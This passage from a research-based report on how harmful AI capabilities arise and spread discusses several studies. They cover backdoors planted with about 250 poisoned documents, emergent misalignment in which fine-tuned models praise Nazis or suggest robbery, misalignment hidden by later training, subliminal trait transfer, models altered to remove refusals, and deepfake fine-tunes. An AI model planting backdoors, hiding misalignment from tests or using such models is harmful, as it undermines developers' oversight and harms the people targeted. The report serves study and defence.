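Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so the team also tried to teach the models the missing biology. They fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers on risky biology. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after pre-training. One such safeguard quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't much for a determined attacker. They think good data may be harder to get than computing power, since WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests.

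The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. They did well on biology questions when the team gave them a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web may therefore recover much of what the filter removed.

In another experiment the team added documents with deliberately false biology, expecting scores to fall further, but they often rose. The false documents can't have taught the models correct facts. The team suspects that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit weaknesses in the exam. This is a good reason not to read much into small changes in a multiple-choice score.

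*Deep Ignorance* is about a capability, and only part of one, because making a weapon takes far more than passing a virology exam. Filtering seems to work less well on propensities. When other teams removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to trick after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tentatively suggest that a filter can remove a precise scientific fact because it appears in few documents. They suggest that a model can pick up a readiness to insult people or go along with a harmful request from many sources, because it doesn't depend on precise facts.

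Companies may know more about filtering data for safety than they publish. According to EleutherAI's web summary of the *Deep Ignorance* study, some developers said they did such filtering, but none had described their method, how much data they removed or how the filtering affected capabilities.

### Adding a few poisoned documents

Researchers can also test a suspected cause by adding it to clean data. Souly, Rando and colleagues did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents where a developer is likely to collect them. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Their documents gave a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. They chose a fairly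 harmless backdoor that makes the model write gibberish.

Souly and colleagues tested the same numbers of poisoned documents on models of different sizes. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would mean that poisoning larger models takes far more documents, because they train on more data. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each of these eight set-ups and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

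The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at all four model sizes with 250. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged, and with 250 or 500 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every size.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. If the effect had depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest. It didn't need that many, likely because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean data.

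The team also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. These backdoors change a model's propensity to answer harmful requests, but they can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

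The study's largest model was small by industry standards, and the behaviours it tested were simple. The team didn't check whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive a company's usual post-training, though in a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The study therefore doesn't show that someone could poison ChatGPT with 250 web pages. The team also held back code and data that might help an attacker, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

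### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, and his colleagues changed only the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for code, with answers that contained security holes and didn't warn the user about them. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and talked of taking over the world. The team called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means that a model acts against its developers' intentions.

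*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls in the experiment. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The effect therefore seemed to depend on the answers putting the user at risk without a good reason, not on the security holes alone.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley's team got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions it had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance.

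#### Replications

OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect within months. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each kind, with three seeds. Only the incorrect advice produced broad misalignment. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

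Rewarding bad advice through reinforcement learning had a similar effect. More realistic training had weaker effects. With human-written text, the team found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Training in which models cheated on real coding tasks made them more deceptive but not broadly misaligned.

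Schreiber and Goldstein, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, using two seeds for each open-weight model. They then had the models complete 240 sentences three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the open-weight models showed it clearly with both seeds. Three more showed it with one seed.

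| Model | Parameters (billions) | Effect, seed 1 | Effect, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The effect is how many points worse the model trained on insecure code scored than an otherwise identical model trained on secure code. Asterisks mark statistically significant results. A team that trained Llama-3.1-70B only once might have reported a clear effect or no clear effect, depending on the random seed.

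Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that insecure code lowers alignment consistently only in models above 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits that pattern, since it found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models of more than 200 billion parameters. But the threshold is less sharp than it sounds, because Llama's effect, averaged over its two seeds, is about 1.5, larger than Qwen3-235B's 1.1, yet only Qwen's counts as "consistent". Larger models did tend to show larger effects (a correlation of 0.67), but a few very large models account for most of that correlation, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate.

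The kind of training data matters at least as much. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, though some of the test sentences were also about people's safety, so the training was closer to the test. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% after fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5% on financial data and 27.3% on sports data, measured on questions from outside those fields.

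#### Cures that may hide the problem

Several simple remedies for misalignment appear to work. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared, so a developer could often stop training early. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 good examples.

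Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that later training on good examples can hide misalignment without removing it. They trained models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models passed the standard tests but could still misbehave when a question resembled the original coding tasks.

Mixing good data with bad had a similar result. In one experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. The team also found misalignment after training on the "teaching" version of the insecure code when the questions contained similar cues, which weakens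 one of Betley's original controls.

Dubiński's team knew which cues to try because they had chosen the training data. Someone with only the finished model might have tested it for weeks without mentioning fish. The team didn't study early stopping as a remedy, so it may or may not have the same flaw.

#### Where the bad character comes from

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", became more active after training on bad advice. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced the misbehaviour. This is also a with-and-without experiment, and it requires white-box access but not retraining.

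The team thinks fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model had already learned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some support for this, since a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would later answer badly. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source in the pre-training data by searching a million web documents for text related to persona features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. To show that these stories are the cause, somebody would have to pre-train a model without them.

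All this work concerns propensity, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. GPT-4o could presumably describe a bank robbery before anyone fine-tuned it, but the fine-tuning made it more likely to recommend one. A developer can change this kind of tendency by accident, and it can also pass to other models through distillation.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

A yes-or-no test can make a gradual change look like a threshold, and researchers have argued for years about this problem in measuring capabilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. (Betley uses "emergent" differently.) If dangerous abilities appear this way, tests of small models give little warning.

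Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the jumps were a "mirage" produced by how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step (p) | Chance of completing all ten steps (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
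| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Suppose a task has ten steps and p is the model's chance of getting each one right. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 as models grow, the score for the whole task stays close to zero and the models seem unable to do it. If p then rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the score jumps from 35% to 60%. Measuring p would show steady progress throughout. In a test of a dangerous ability, a model with p = 0.5 would probably fail the whole task in all of 100 attempts, so testers should score the separate steps as well as the final result.

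The arithmetic doesn't explain why p rises or how large a model must be to reach a given p. It also assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which real steps rarely are. A model that corrects its mistakes can have a much higher success rate than p¹⁰.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that smoother scoring measures remove some jumps but not all. In some cases, models trained the same way but from different random seeds fall into two groups with very different scores.

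*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, the processing stages its input passes through. This result shows that real thresholds can exist, but not that any dangerous ability has one.

Schaeffer's team was probably right about many of the reported jumps, but this is only partly reassuring. An attacker needs the whole task to work, so even a smooth rise in p can take a model from useless to useful quite quickly.

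### Searching the training data

Researchers who can't afford to retrain a model can still search its training data if the developer has published it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that has since largely wound down, reported finding child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. The observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes LAION-5B as a public dataset of billions of images used to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

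David Thiel, the Observatory's chief technologist, wrote the full report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). According to Fortune (2023), he used PhotoDNA, Microsoft software that finds pictures similar to known ones. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the Observatory examined more than 32 million entries. The Observatory found at least 1,008 abuse images, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find child abuse images in training data for AI image generators*, and LAION, the German non-profit that published the dataset, temporarily withdrew it. The count is a minimum because the Observatory checked only a small part of the dataset.

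The audit found illegal pictures in the training data but did not show how much they had added to the generators' ability to produce realistic abuse images. Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Thiel, said only that such content may have contributed. A generator might have gained some of the same ability by combining things it had learned from lawful pictures. Researchers could test this by comparing models trained with and without the illegal pictures, but they would have to train a model on illegal material. Developers don't need the answer before they act, since these pictures don't belong in a training set whatever their effect.

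#### Tracing text with OLMo

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the training data for its OLMo language models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues at Ai2, the University of Washington, Berkeley and Stanford built *OLMoTrace* (2025), a tool that compares a model's output with trillions of tokens of training text.

OLMoTrace relies on a suffix array, an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. A computer can find a phrase in it quickly, much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the tool first splits the model's output into tokens. From the start of each word, it finds the longest stretch that also appears word for word in the training data. It then trims the matches so that they don't cut words in half and discards any match that lies inside a longer one.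 In a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, for example, it matched the phrase "Born on March 30, 1968, in".

If a model gave instructions for something dangerous, a researcher could use OLMoTrace to look for their source, but it finds only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of the tool on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on very short pieces, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first. Each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many other files also contained.

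An exact match doesn't prove that a document caused the output either. The same sentence may appear in thousands of places, or the model may have learned the fact from a paraphrase. Researchers therefore also work on training data attribution, which tries to identify the examples that caused an output. *TRAK* (2023) describes one way to test such a method. Researchers fine-tune a model on a set of article abstracts and compare its answers before and after to see which facts it learned. Then they check whether the method can find the abstracts that contain those facts.

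#### Restarting Pythia halfway

EleutherAI's Pythia models let researchers run experiments on pre-training without training a model from scratch. EleutherAI published the code, copies of the models saved at many points during training, and the other settings needed to resume training from each one. Souly and colleagues took the 6.9-billion-parameter model from the halfway point and trained it for 300 more steps with different shares of poisoned text, from 0.1% to 5%. This time the poisoned text taught the model to switch from English to German when it saw the trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, so the team's main finding also held for this new behaviour.

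O'Brien and colleagues used Pythia's design for their filtered models and published them along with the unfiltered one. On EleutherAI's download page for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, they invite others to look for attacks that restore the missing knowledge. A university lab can now study matched models it could not have afforded to train, but only to answer questions about this kind of filtering. To test another suspected cause in pre-training, somebody has to pay for more training.

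## Following how harmful capabilities spread

Once a model has a harmful capability, the capability can appear in other models and products in four ways. People can copy an open-weight model and alter the copy. A developer can distil the model by training another one on its outputs. Many companies can build products on the same model. Another developer can later produce the same capability independently.

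A remedy for one route by which a harmful capability spreads often does nothing about another. Deleting an open-weight model from a website won't remove the capability from a model that a rival company trained itself. When a company repairs its model, the fix reaches products that call the model through an API, but not old copies that people run on their own computers. Researchers therefore need evidence of which route a capability took.

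| Route | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Copying and altering | The new model's parameters closely match the original's, and it still has the capability |
| Distillation | A student trained on the teacher's outputs gains the trait, and an identical student trained on an ordinary model's outputs doesn't |
| Many products relying on one model | The products use the same model and fail on the same cases more often than products built on different models |
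| Independent development | A developer reaches the capability later, without the earlier model's parameters or outputs |

Similar test scores can't show that one model got a skill from another, because both may have learned it from the same web pages. A model can also get skills from others by more than one route. Stanford's Alpaca, for example, was both an altered copy of LLaMA and a distillation of an OpenAI model.

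### Mapping what depends on what

To find out what a faulty model could affect, researchers need a record of what people have built on it. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), CRFM's attempt at such a record, lists datasets, models and applications as "assets" and shows the links between them. Some links are technical, such as Bing's reliance on GPT-4, and others are between organisations, such as Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI. In March 2023 the record had 262 assets and 356 links, which the researchers had found by hand.

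To trace a problem, a researcher starts at one asset and follows the links to those that depend on it. The links from LAION-5B, the dataset in which the Stanford Internet Observatory found abuse images, would lead to Stable Diffusion and then to whatever people had built on it. The project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), gives the example of working out which products would be affected if OpenAI's API went down. The researchers compare this tracing to a car recall, in which the manufacturer has to know which cars contain a faulty part.

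A link between a model and a product shows only that a problem in the model could spread to the product. The product might use the model just to summarise invoices, with filters that block everything else, so somebody still has to test the product.

For open-weight models, researchers can draw much bigger maps automatically. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, lets uploaders name the "parent" model they started from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these records to draw family trees among 1.86 million models. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 recorded descendants, in a family spanning five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantised (compressed to run on smaller computers) and five were fine-tuned. Only two of the 18 had children of their own.

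According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), most downloads on Hugging Face went to original models or models one step removed from an original, and 7% went to models further removed.

Licence restrictions tend to disappear as a model family grows. Laufer and colleagues compared licences in about 320,000 parent–child pairs and found that the child's licence differed from the parent's in 15% of them, usually by being more permissive. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, restricts sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When a Gemma derivative had a different licence, the new licence most often had no such terms.

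Derivative models also tend to have less documentation. A "model card" is the page where a developer describes a model's uses, limits and risks. On average, the parent model's card was about twice as long as the child's, and about 30% of derivative models had cards whose wording suggests that software wrote them. Someone choosing a model three generations removed from the original may therefore find no mention of a risk that the original developer described in detail.

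Laufer and colleagues also found that "sibling" models resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. But they compared descriptions of the models, such as the listed languages and tasks, not their behaviour, so the trees can't show whether the grandchild of a dangerous model is also dangerous.

#### What undocumented links hide

Many links are missing from these maps. The Ecosystem Graphs researchers call undisclosed dependencies the "dark matter" of the ecosystem. For example, a company that sells a chatbot may never say which model it runs on. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face have a parent listed. Some of the others are originals with no parent, but nobody knows how many.

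Researchers disagree on what share of models have any documentation. Horwitz and colleagues write that over 60% have none, though elsewhere in the same paper they say over 50%. Laufer and colleagues found a model card for 67%. The estimates may differ because the two teams treated nearly empty cards differently.

If researchers discover a backdoor in a popular base model, they can warn the makers of derivatives that name it as a parent, but the makers of other derivatives may not know they have anything to check. Failing to name the parent also hides the data a derivative learned from, since it inherits the parent's training. And it can make products look more varied than they are, because ten chatbots from ten companies may all be versions of one model.

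When there is no record of which model another was built from, researchers can sometimes work it out from the models' parameters. Fine-tuning usually changes parameters only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's parameters resemble those of its parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports that its method reconstructed a family network of more than 500 models from their parameters. The method needs those parameters, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. It's also unlikely to reveal distillation, because the student may have started from an unrelated model.

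### Copies without safeguards

Taking down a harmful open-weight model works poorly once other people have copied it. 10a Labs, an AI security company, searched Hugging Face for language models that people had altered to remove their trained refusals. Its *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 of these published between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 per altered model. Most people who compress the models are not the ones who altered them, so if an altered model disappears, a copy usually remains online under another account. Some copies are also on other websites.

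Removing refusals adds no knowledge, so an altered copy of a model that knows little about viruses is still a poor guide to them.

Three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies, which makes them an obvious place for Hugging Face to act. One of them, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from the site along with its models. The count doesn't show how many of those copies were also available elsewhere, so it's unclear how much this reduced the supply.

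10a Labs searched for candidates by keyword and used GPT-5 to sort them, so its totals are approximate. They also count Hugging Face pages rather than distinct models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports 11,598 uncensored language models on the site. This is close to 10a Labs' total of 11,635, which includes copies, but the searches covered different periods, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Hugging Face had flagged only about 17% of the 11,598 as not suitable for all audiences.

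10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model, which is better evidence of how people use these models than a count of the models themselves. It classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

#### Deepfake generators

Altering a model can also add a harmful capability. An ordinary image generator can produce a convincing picture of a stranger, and fine-tuning can teach it to produce pictures of a particular woman without her consent.

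In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how common such variants had become. They collected every model variant tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and found 34,439. People had downloaded these 14.9 million times by December 2024, an average of about 430 downloads each. The first had appeared only in November 2022, when the site opened.

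Most of the variants (80%) were tagged LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Judging by model descriptions and online guides, 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a powerful home computer were enough. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The team read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out rarely used ones. About 2,080 were meant to depict real people, and 96% of those people were women.

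The larger count relies on tags that uploaders chose. An initial check suggested that models with the tag were almost always for realistic pictures of identifiable people. The team didn't generate any images, for ethical reasons, and download counts don't show how many pictures users made, if any. The count also leaves out variants traded privately. Only 14.5% of the variants had the tag "sexy", but Civitai forbids suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders have a reason to hide what a variant is for.

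Hawkins and colleagues have good evidence about supply but weaker evidence about harm. Their study shows how quickly thousands of people can adapt a general model to a purpose that the hosting site's rules discourage.

### Traits hidden in distilled data

When a developer distils a model, reading the outputs and deleting anything objectionable may not stop unwanted traits from passing to the student. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student can pick up a trait that never visibly appears in the data, which they called subliminal learning.

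*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing more than numbers and separators. Next they fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. The student says "cat" more often than before. Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. They found it for only four animals in an open-weight Qwen model.

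A preference for cats is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that other teams have passed on backdoors in a similar way. It also notes that the animal tests are ambiguous, because a student that keeps answering "owl" may have acquired the teacher's preference for owls or may just be more likely to mention them.

#### Why a shared base model helps

Cloud's team explained the effect by the parameters that teacher and student have in common at the start. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let both models begin with the same parameters, and let the teacher's trait shift its parameters by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters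 by

ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved towards the teacher, multiply this movement by the teacher's shift:

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, so copying the teacher's numbers never moves the student directly away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer. Because the two models started from the same parameters, moving closer may also bring the student nearer to the teacher's view of cats. If they had started from different parameters, the same shift could have a different effect in each. The argument applies only to a small step and doesn't establish how large the effect will be.

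Cloud's results fitted this account, since transfer through numbers largely required teacher and student to share a base model. Some later results are similar. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested students trained on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Qwen student then named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting was run only once.

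In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the condition most thoroughly, using small open models that differ in known ways. For each type of pair, they counted the students that named the target animal more readily than any control student did. They then measured how much those students had gained over their own controls.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control (%) | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
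|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

Every type of pair showed more transfer than chance would explain, so transfer doesn't strictly require a shared base model, although sharing one makes a great difference in this test. Most of the experiments used Pythia models with only 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfer between different models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined.

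A shared base matters less in another common kind of distillation, where the student learns from the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token, not just from the teacher's finished text. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, a teacher made from a different model influenced the student more than one made from the student's own base. The training text didn't mention bears, but the student could still learn from the teacher's probabilities for the word "bear". When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation in a related test, transfer fell sharply.

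#### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning reliably passes on anything. They found that it depended on the LoRA settings and disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's parameters. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the chat. In one experiment with a teacher model that favored wolves, the student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions were the same as in training. With no instructions, it named them in 12.9%, compared with 8.9% before training.

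Tang and colleagues got the effect in a small Pythia model while training all the parameters, so it isn't just an artifact of LoRA. Its fragility is only partly reassuring, because a tester who uses different opening instructions from those in the training data could miss a trait that ordinary users will see.

Developers can reduce the risk by choosing a teacher from a different model family, but they shouldn't rely on it. Two other teams have passed preferences from one family to another through ordinary prose, after filtering out any mention of those preferences. Prose can carry far more information than lists of numbers, and developers are more likely to use it.

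### When every product fails the same person

When many products rely on one model, the same fault can affect all of them without anyone copying or training anything. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) gives an example from hiring, where more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, use the same service to screen CVs. An applicant whose CV the software misreads may get rejected by one employer after another.

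Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). Take the share of people whom every system fails, and divide it by the share you would expect if the systems failed independently. For k systems with failure rates f₁ to fₖ, the ratio is

(observed share failed by all k systems) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ).

Suppose three systems each fail 10% of people. If the failures are independent, all three should fail the same 0.1% of people (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 10 in every 10,000. If all three actually fail the same 2%, or 200 in every 10,000, the ratio of observed to expected joint failures is 20.

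A high ratio doesn't prove that the systems share a model, because some cases are hard for any system. If one applicant in ten has an unusual CV, and three systems each misread 55% of unusual CVs and 5% of ordinary ones, each system fails 10% of people overall. Even if the systems have nothing in common and their errors on any given CV are independent, all three will fail about 1.7% of people, which gives a ratio of nearly 17. Researchers therefore have to compare systems that share a component with similar systems that don't.

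*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) states that the experiments by Bommasani and colleagues support the idea that shared components make systems fail the same people. A follow-up by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) also reported homogeneous outcomes in machine learning systems already in use. Schmidt Sciences lists the follow-up among the results of a project it funded.

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much this matters. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using a single algorithm everywhere makes it more likely that some people get shut out everywhere. They warn against relying on the comparison with farming, where planting only one crop raises the risk that the whole harvest fails. Raghavan himself helped formalise the worry in 2021, when he and Jon Kleinberg showed that a shared algorithm can leave decision-makers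 worse off overall even when it looks like the best choice for each of them.

A simple calculation partly supports their doubt. If three employers share a system that fails 1% of applicants, all three fail the same 1%, and the ratio is 10,000. If they use three independent systems that each fail 30%, the ratio is only 1, but all three fail 2.7% of applicants. The ratio measures how much failures overlap, so anyone judging the harm also needs to know how many people the systems fail in total.

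Researchers could apply the same measure to harmful capabilities by counting prompts instead of people. If ten chatbots run on one model, a prompt that gets past the model's refusals may work on all ten. The companies' own filters could reduce this overlap, and the ratio would measure by how much.

### How soon other developers catch up

Even if nobody copies a model or trains on its outputs, another developer may reach the same capability later. Researchers can estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones by measuring the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score and an open-weight model first matching it.

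In November 2025 the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the lag between open-weight models and the leading models at less than a year and reported that it had shortened. A single figure for all capabilities doesn't show how long a particular dangerous skill takes to become freely available. Open-weight developers might catch up quickly in mathematics and slowly in breaking into computer networks, or the reverse.

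How the lag is measured can also change the estimate. A developer whose training data included the test questions will seem to have caught up sooner than it did. Counting from a closed model's release date makes the lag look too short if the company kept the model to itself for months before releasing it.

A later date doesn't prove that a capability was developed independently, because the second developer may have distilled the first one's model. Published training data would let researchers check for another model's outputs, though a developer can train on a rival's outputs without meaning to, because web pages now include a great deal of text written by chatbots. Developers also use each other's methods, so independence is a matter of degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that closed developers often adopt methods from open-weight models, and that advances in closed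 systems inform open research.

### What an open release adds

The benefit of keeping a model's weights private depends partly on how long it takes someone else to publish an equally capable model. If that takes eight months, withholding the weights gives people about eight months to prepare defences.

This is part of the reasoning behind the "marginal risk" test for open release, which assesses how much a model adds to the harm people can already do with existing tools. For example, a model that explains how to pick a lock adds very little if the same instructions are in every library. To apply the test, researchers name a particular threat, such as fake sexual images of real people. They work out what someone could do without the new model and how well existing defences work against it, then estimate what changes when the model is available.

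Deepfakes show why the comparison is necessary and why it is difficult. People made fake sexual images with Photoshop long before image generators existed, so the existence of such images doesn't show that open models made things worse. But each Photoshop picture takes skill and effort, while a model variant made for deepfakes can produce any number of pictures after a few minutes of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, modified open-weight generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This shows that offenders prefer them to other AI tools, but it doesn't show how much less material there would be without them.

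The effect of any single release is harder to judge. Uploads of "Celebrity" variants to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released its Flux image model. By December, 44% of the new Flux LoRA variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai depicted real people. They think Flux made deepfakes easier to produce, and the timing is consistent with that. But some uploaders may have switched from Stable Diffusion, and nobody can observe what they would have done if Flux had stayed private.

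Critics of the marginal risk test object that small additions accumulate. Suppose ten open models come out one after another, and each makes a certain kind of attack 5% more common than it was before. Each developer can truthfully say that its release added little, but after all ten, attacks are 63% more common (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The test misses this because each release becomes one of the "existing tools" that the next is compared with.

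Researchers can compare a new model with what was available on a fixed date as well as with the latest models. If ten developers release models in turn, comparing the tenth model with the latest ones is fairer to its developer, which didn't cause the effects of the other nine. The comparison with a fixed date is more useful to a government because it has to deal with the effects of all ten.

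## How government institutes test models

Governments want to find dangerous capabilities before a model is released, while the developer can still strengthen its safeguards and likely targets can still prepare. To do this they need access to the unreleased model, but developers in Britain and the United States have no general legal duty to provide it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked on these terms since 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that AISI relies on the goodwill of the leading developers and that only new legislation could change this.

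### One test, from access to publication

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave AISI access to test the model's hacking skills. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* doesn't describe Anthropic's offer of access, how long the testers had, or whether Anthropic saw the findings before they were published. These details affect how independent a test is.

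The testers told the model to attack and gave it network access, so the tests measured its capability to attack, not its propensity to do so. They began with "capture the flag" challenges, which require a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model had completed before April 2025. But each challenge tests a skill in isolation, while a real attack requires dozens of steps across many machines.

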